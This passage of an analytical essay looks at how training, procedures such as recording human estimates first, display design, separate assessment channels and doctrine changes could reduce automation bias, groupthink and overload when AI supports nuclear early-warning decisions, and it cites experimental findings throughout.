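The experts in the Taiwan exercise asked how the AI works. A president who asked this in a rehearsal would not have to spend time on it in a crisis. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that a group's training and earlier experience with an AI could determine whether the AI does more good than harm. They hope hands-on practice will teach people a tool's strengths and weaknesses and help them use it quickly when time is short.

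Practice with a machine helps people judge it only if they see it fail sometimes. A rehearsal in which the AI is always right would make leaders faster and more confident, but it would also give them the kind of record that made Burga's participants more willing to strike.

No controlled trial yet shows that rehearsals with senior leaders reduce overload, groupthink or automation bias. The European Leadership Network's 2026 workshop came closest, but it had no comparison group. The main argument for rehearsal is that no other kind of training tests the whole sequence at once.

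### A sample exercise

An exercise could test the essay's claim about overload and groupthink. The team could consist of two watch officers at different command posts, an intelligence adviser, a military adviser and a president or a stand-in. Over several days, they would work through twenty fifteen-minute crises with software that combines the sensor data and estimates the chance of an attack.

The software is right in sixteen crises, four of which involve a real attack. In two others it warns of an attack that is not happening, and in the remaining two it dismisses a real one. The players know that it can fail but not when or how often. Each crisis runs as follows.

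1. Every player receives some facts in common and at least one that nobody else has. One officer might know that a radar which should have detected the missiles shows nothing, while the intelligence adviser knows that the other country has announced a test.
2. Each player privately writes down the chance of an attack before seeing the software's estimate.
3. The software presents its assessment. Players can open the original sensor data, and the simulator records what they open and when. They then write down a second estimate.
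4. The team holds a timed conference. Observers note which of the privately held facts come up, who raises a doubt and what happens to it.
5. The president decides whether to dismiss the alarm, take precautions, wait for more evidence or order retaliation, and also writes down an estimate.
6. The organisers reveal what happened and replay the moments at which an important fact got lost.

For comparison, other teams would practise for the same number of hours with software that never fails and with everyone given the same facts. Some months later, all the teams would face new crises, including a kind of fault none of them had seen.

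The organisers can tell whether training has reduced automation bias or only increased distrust by measuring, before and after training, the gap between the share of right assessments a team follows and the share of wrong ones. Suppose a team follows 95 percent of right assessments and 70 percent of wrong ones before training, a gap of 25 points. If it follows 90 percent and 20 percent afterwards, the gap has grown to 70 points and the team has become better at telling right assessments from wrong ones. If it instead follows 55 percent and 30 percent, the gap is still 25 points, and the team catches more errors only because it has become more suspicious of every assessment.

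The organisers would measure overload by varying the number of reports while keeping the decisive facts the same. If players miss a radar reading among 90 reports but find it among 30, volume is the likely cause. To test for groupthink, the organisers would compare what players think privately with what they say in the group. A player who privately puts the chance of an attack at 20 percent but agrees aloud that one is under way is deferring or conforming. If the private estimate rises to 80 percent after a discussion that produced no new evidence, the group has changed the player's mind, which is closer to what Janis's theory describes.

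The organisers should judge decisions by the evidence available at the time, not by how the crisis turned out. They would also have to keep the exercise away from live equipment to avoid another false alarm like the one in November 1979.

A convincing trial would be large. If training reduced errors as much as exposure did in Reichenbach's experiment, from 20.4 to 4.5 percent, researchers would need about 67 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect with one fault per team. Testing each team on several faults would lower that number, but there would still be too few presidents to fill the teams, so most of the evidence would have to come from officers and stand-ins, with senior leaders joining a few sessions.

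### Limits of training

Real machine failures may be years apart, so people would have to remember the lesson for a long time. In Reichenbach's experiment, trust in the aid fell sharply after an early failure and took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover. People kept checking thoroughly even after their trust had recovered, but the session lasted no more than about two hours. An officer who sees a dozen correct reports per shift would pass twenty during the second shift, and the experiment did not test whether the habit of checking would last for a month. Refresher exercises seem sensible, although nobody knows how often an officer would need them.

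Rarity also makes it hard to certify a team as safe. Even if a team catches all ten faults hidden in exercises, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Exercise faults may also be easier to catch than real ones, because players know that organisers often hide faults.

The same suspicion could make people reject a correct warning. The published results of the two spacecraft experiments don't include how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so they cannot show whether exposure to failures improves judgment or partly just makes people warier. Some extra doubt may be worth having before a launch order, since a mistaken order could start a nuclear war, but it would be harmful if it stopped a watch officer from telephoning another command post.

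Software updates also make training harder, because people learn the faults of the version they train with, and an update may remove those and introduce others. Amoroso and colleagues point out that AI systems can make mistakes that human perception would easily avoid, and that nobody can tell from good average accuracy which cases will go wrong. Trainers therefore cannot list every failure in advance. If the protection from training is as specific as Bahner and colleagues found, practice with an old version's faults may do little to prepare people for new ones. It may be safer to teach a routine that does not depend on knowing the fault, such as comparing the software's assessment with data from a sensor it does not use.

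Amoroso and colleagues argue that verifying the output of an early-warning AI could use up the time the AI saves. If software shortens the analysis from six minutes to one and a proper check takes four, the president gains only one minute. Practice might reduce the check to two minutes, but a team trained to check thoroughly will still be slower than one that accepts the answer without checking.

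People can also fail to apply what they learn in an exercise if their superiors reward different behaviour. Amoroso and colleagues discuss press reports, based on anonymous Israeli sources, about AI systems that generated lists of bombing targets in Gaza. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack. Another said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. If these accounts are accurate, training in scepticism would have made little difference, because staff had neither the time nor the encouragement to apply it.

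The president has the final authority over a nuclear decision but may have practised less than anyone else involved. Little is public about how often presidents personally rehearse one. The students in Reichenbach's experiment practised for about four hours on their first day, before they had seen the automated aid. A president who rehearsed for an hour a year would need a full four-year term to match that, and the successor would have to start again. Stand-ins can help to train the staff, but they cannot show how a particular president reacts when an adviser contradicts the computer.

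Because a president will never have much time to rehearse, training should probably concentrate on a few habits rather than on how the software works. One is to ask which advisers had formed a view before they saw the machine's assessment. Another is to ask what evidence would show that the assessment was wrong. A president could practise both in an hour, provided that the machine's assessment was wrong in some of the rehearsals.

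## Procedures and system design beyond training

A president who rehearses for an hour a year may have forgotten the training by the time an alarm comes, but procedures and equipment can still help. For example, software can withhold its assessment until each adviser has entered an estimate, so that advisers make their first estimates without seeing it, even if they don't remember why that matters.

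### Does the fault lie in the structure of the decision?

On a structural view, these failures come from how the decision is arranged. There are only minutes to decide, one person has the final word, and a machine's answer may arrive before anyone has formed an opinion. If this view is right, experts should be about as vulnerable as beginners, and changing the arrangement should change the error rate even with the same people.

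Evidence is mixed on whether experience protects people from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in the cancer-screening study described earlier, wrong AI advice misled even very experienced radiologists after ten correct suggestions had built up their trust. But *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false AI findings on brain scans misled only the less experienced readers. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of those scans as normal without AI and only 23 percent with it, while very experienced readers rated 63 percent as normal with and without it. Each group made only thirty readings per condition, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on very experienced readers, but a purely structural theory does not predict this result.

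The way work is arranged affects experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists who saw an AI's assessment after making their own moved about halfway towards it on average, and that the AI influenced them more under time pressure. Moving halfway is not necessarily bias, because averaging two equally good estimates is sensible. Haste may also have made the pathologists' own estimates worse, which could justify relying more on the AI. Still, system design and skill both seem to matter, so training and redesign can be used together. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that putting a human in the loop gives a false sense of security unless design, organisation and doctrine account for automation bias.

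### Recording a human judgment first

People who see a machine's answer first tend to start from it and look for reasons to accept it. If they record their own estimate beforehand, they can compare the two and explain any difference. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt automatic acceptance.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click to see it, or wait thirty seconds for it.

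| Found the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing procedures more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, though people without an AI still did much better on those questions. Overall, forcing brought no significant gain. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people under forcing did about five points worse when it was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduces reliance on correct advice. The three procedures did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting.

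If those figures held elsewhere, forcing would gain 19 points when the machine is wrong and lose five when it is right. With a machine that errs once in a hundred cases, forcing would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 26 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A mistaken launch order easily meets that condition, but a mistaken order to start bomber engines might not.

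In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who had to diagnose before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers after seeing it. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. For life-threatening findings, the order made little difference. This is mildly reassuring for nuclear decisions, although the radiologists were not under time pressure.

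People can still change their minds after making an early judgment. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4. Doctors who answered before consulting it scored 75 percent at first and 82 percent after revising. Those who could use it from the start scored 85 percent. The difference between 82 and 85 was not significant, although the doctors who had it from the start did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI's output showed where its assessment and the doctor's agreed and differed, and commented on both, whereas the radiologists saw only a probability and a flag. People may be more willing to revise their judgment when a contrary answer comes with a reason.

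Forcing procedures can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three of them did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

The added time looks modest. Diagnosing first did not slow the radiologists, and it added 57 seconds to the doctors' average of about eleven minutes, which was not a statistically significant increase. When Everett and colleagues left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the increase was 92 seconds and statistically significant. Advisers in a nuclear conference could all write down a probability at once in perhaps fifteen seconds, but a compulsory thirty-second wait would use a sixth of a president's time if only three minutes were available.

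### What the display shows

A display can push people towards a conclusion without stating anything false. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same satellite image, but the red box adds an interpretation and a sense of urgency.

Showing the machine's uncertainty could help people rely on it less when that uncertainty is high, but the evidence is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on housing estimates in which a confidence score helped people judge when to trust a model. In the meal experiment, however, stating the AI's confidence did no better than an explanation alone. A confidence score is also only as good as the testing behind it, which is a particular problem for nuclear warning.

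*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. This suggests that systems should show their sources in a form people can check at a glance. For example, a display reading "Satellite: five launches. Radar: nothing, though it should have detected them two minutes ago" would be more useful than a page on how the software weighed the sensors.

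*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises displays that explain only the machine's own decision, and proposes "hypothesis-driven" support. For a missile alarm, this could mean showing the evidence for and against an attack, a test launch and a fault, without recommending a conclusion. Officers would see conflicting data that a single percentage would hide. But three explanations take longer to read than one answer, and Amoroso and colleagues warn designers against overloading users with irrelevant or excessive information. They also suggest that systems should slow people down at high-stakes decisions and flag when over-reliance is likely.

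### Separate assessment channels

The two-sensor rule protects against a faulty sensor. Separate channels apply the same idea to assessment, with software assessing the data in one channel while officers who cannot see its result assess the original readings in another.

Suppose the officers and the software are each wrong in 5 percent of cases (an invented rate). If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25 percent of cases. If the officers can see the software's answer and copy it half the time, both are wrong in about 2.6 percent, more than ten times as often. The alarm of June 1980 shows the benefit of keeping channels separate, because a mismatch between NORAD's and SAC's displays helped to expose the fault.

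Opinions meant to be independent can easily influence each other. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, which was in the same message, but the transcripts suggested that it did not keep its analysis separate from that answer. Designers who want an independent opinion should therefore withhold the other channel's answer instead of telling the software or the officers to ignore it.

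The channels can work at the same time, so they add little delay when they agree. At these error rates, independent channels would disagree in 9.5 percent of cases, and someone would have to decide what to do. If a launch required both channels to report an attack, the system would give a false alarm in 0.25 percent of cases without an attack and miss 9.75 percent of real attacks. If either report were enough, it would give a false alarm in 9.75 percent of cases without an attack and miss 0.25 percent of real attacks. A sensible compromise would let one channel trigger a conference or a reversible precaution, but require both before anyone recommends a launch.

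This arrangement needs officers who can still read the original data. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop warned that people lose skills as they rely on machines and may panic when those machines fail.

### Devil's advocates and genuine dissenters

Janis wanted someone to play devil's advocate at every meeting. The role makes it safe to criticise and guarantees that somebody looks for flaws. But an adviser with orders to object will do so whether the alarm is real or false, so the president can learn only from the adviser's reasons for objecting.

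A genuine objection is itself evidence that an alarm is false. Suppose a careful adviser objects to 60 percent of false alarms and 10 percent of real ones. If an attack and a false alarm seemed equally likely beforehand, the objection alone should lower the chance of an attack from 50 percent to 14 percent. People may also find it easier to dismiss an argument when they know the speaker does not believe it.

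A procedure can find a dissenter who is keeping quiet, though it cannot create a sincere one. If advisers write down their estimates before the discussion, the chair can ask whoever is furthest from the rest to speak first. This takes about thirty seconds, and a junior officer does not have to volunteer. It fails when everyone has made the same mistake, in which case an appointed critic is better than no critic.

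### AI as the challenger

An AI can play devil's advocate without the career risk or embarrassment a person might face. In the experiment described earlier, however, an AI devil's advocate brought only a small gain in accuracy and did not significantly reduce reliance on wrong predictions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports better results from adapting interventions to users' trust in the AI. Making users stop and consider the AI's advice when their trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their decisions. So did giving them arguments against the AI's answer when trust was high and arguments for it when trust was low. A warning system would need a quick way to measure trust, because an officer could not realistically fill in a questionnaire during an alarm.

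AI could also challenge people's work before a crisis. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, has a programme called REASON to develop software that points out weak arguments and overlooked evidence in analysts' reports. War planners could use similar software to test their assumptions, and they would have weeks to check its criticisms.

During an alarm, an AI that always opposed the advisers' preferred option could be dangerous, because it would argue for launching if they wanted to wait. A safer AI would challenge only irreversible steps. The advisers would also need to avoid trusting it as uncritically as they might have trusted the original machine. Even one objection and a reply could take up a minute of the time available to decide.

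### Education, challenge and institutions

An adviser needs the knowledge to find a flaw in a machine's assessment, permission to point it out and a superior willing to act on it. These needs are a reason to combine education with supportive institutions and challenge functions, which are offices or procedures for questioning assumptions. Education alone could backfire, because people who have taken a course in AI may become overconfident in their ability to spot its mistakes or complacent about checking its output.

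Britain has introduced several ways to challenge defence plans and assessments since the Iraq Inquiry criticised the intelligence behind the 2003 invasion. The Ministry of Defence's 2018 handbook, *The Good Operation*, invites everyone to challenge a plan and explains how to make a "reasonable challenge". In 2022 the ministry set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which uses outside experts, wargames and red teams (groups that argue against a plan or play the adversary). Defence Intelligence, another part of the ministry, supplies information to rebut the office's reports. The same offices could test the recommendations of nuclear warning software, although none of these measures was designed for that purpose.

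Officials can ignore a red team that is too remote from them, while one that is too close may adopt the views it is supposed to question. Leaders can also use a challenge to existing analysis to get the answer they want. Before the Iraq war, the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans offered an alternative to the CIA's intelligence. Douglas Feith, the official responsible, called criticism of the CIA healthy, but Senator Carl Levin accused the office of producing intelligence to support the administration's policy.

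These examples show that governments can organise dissent, but not that doing so improves decisions. Most of the work happens before a crisis, so it takes up none of the few minutes a president has to decide. A 2024 report by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, recommended optional expert briefings immediately before high-stakes meetings that rely on AI-assisted intelligence. Such briefings might suit a crisis lasting days, but a missile warning leaves no time for them.

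### Keeping AI out of some roles

Keeping AI out of a decision removes the risk that a president will over-rely on its recommendation. The Federation of American Scientists recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive parts of nuclear command, such as launch authority. Participants in its workshop worried less about using AI for predictive maintenance or for outputs that people can check without time pressure. This suggests restricting AI most where a mistake would do great harm and nobody could catch it in time.

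Restricting AI slows decisions. An AI might assess sensor data minutes sooner than people, or notice an attack they would miss. Kahn points out that human control can also add to the load on people under stress. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

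The catapult example is good evidence that keeping a person in control is not always safer. But engineers can test a flight computer on real launches, whereas no one has tested warning software on a real nuclear attack. The argument for speed is stronger for detection, where people can check one sensor against another, than for recommending retaliation.

A ban limited to the launch decision would not cover the intelligence reports that go into a briefing, and neither do the existing political promises. An adversary also might not trust the ban. The workshop participants feared that states would suspect one another of connecting early warning to automatic launch.

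### Lengthening the time to decide

Leaders can gain time by changing their plans as well as by speeding up analysis. They could give up launch on warning and decide after warheads have landed, or modify land-based missiles so that crews need longer to launch them. Either change would also reduce information overload, since an officer who cannot review 90 reports in ten minutes could review them in an hour.

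Waiting also tests a warning more conclusively than any display can, because if an alarm of an intercontinental attack is false, no missiles will land within about half an hour. By comparison, faster software might save a few minutes, minus the time needed to check its answer. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with changes in doctrine before adopting it, because such changes might bring similar benefits at less risk.

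The strongest objection is that deterrence could weaken, because an enemy who knew that the United States would not launch on warning might hope to destroy its land-based missiles and command posts in a first strike. Submarines at sea reduce that danger because they are hard to find and could retaliate later, but only if someone with authority survives and can reach them. If missiles were taken off alert, putting them back on alert in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack, and both sides might hurry to do it first. Keeping the land-based missiles also has strong political support in the United States.

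Podvig, a specialist in nuclear forces, has proposed a compromise in which countries would keep their forces off alert most of the time and return them to alert in a crisis. In an analysis by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, half of all false alarms occurred in periods of low tension, so the compromise might address about half of them. The other half occurred during crises, which take up far less time. If crises take up 5 percent of the time (a hypothetical figure), false alarms are 19 times as frequent in a crisis as in quieter periods. Forces would therefore be on alert when false alarms were most frequent and leaders were most ready to believe them.

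### Where the remedies help and where they conflict

The times below are rough estimates for a short missile-warning conference.

| Remedy | Overload | Groupthink and deference | Automation bias | Time in the conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment before the machine's | Slightly worse | Helps reveal private doubts | Helps, but also weakens reliance on good advice | 15 seconds |
| Display of sources and conflicts | Better if brief, worse if long | Little direct effect | Helps if checking is easy | 20 seconds |
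| Separate channels | Worse for whoever reconciles them | Helps | Helps | 60 seconds if they disagree |
| Hearing the adviser furthest from the rest | Slightly worse | Helps | Helps if that adviser doubts the machine | 30 seconds |
| AI challenger | Worse | May help | May help, or shift trust to a second machine | 60 seconds |
| Challenge offices | No direct effect in the conference | Help with plans | Help test the machine in advance | None |
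| Limits on AI roles | May be worse | Little direct effect | Removes it from that step | Loses whatever the AI would save |
| Longer decision time | Better | Mixed | Helps if people use it to check | Adds minutes or hours |

The conflicts mostly come from asking people to read, say or compare more. A long explanation meant to expose a machine's mistake can overload an officer, and a hurried officer is more likely to accept the machine's answer without reading the explanation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much forced interruption can increase mental load and lower performance. Longer decision time is the main exception, but even that could let a close-knit group settle on a shared mistake.

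Recording estimates, reading the display, comparing channels that disagree and hearing the outlying adviser would take 125 seconds in all. A president with three minutes would have 55 seconds left to hear the options and choose, compared with almost five minutes for a president with seven. With only three minutes, it would make sense for the watch officers to record their estimates and compare the channels before the president joins the call, then report any disagreement in their first sentence.
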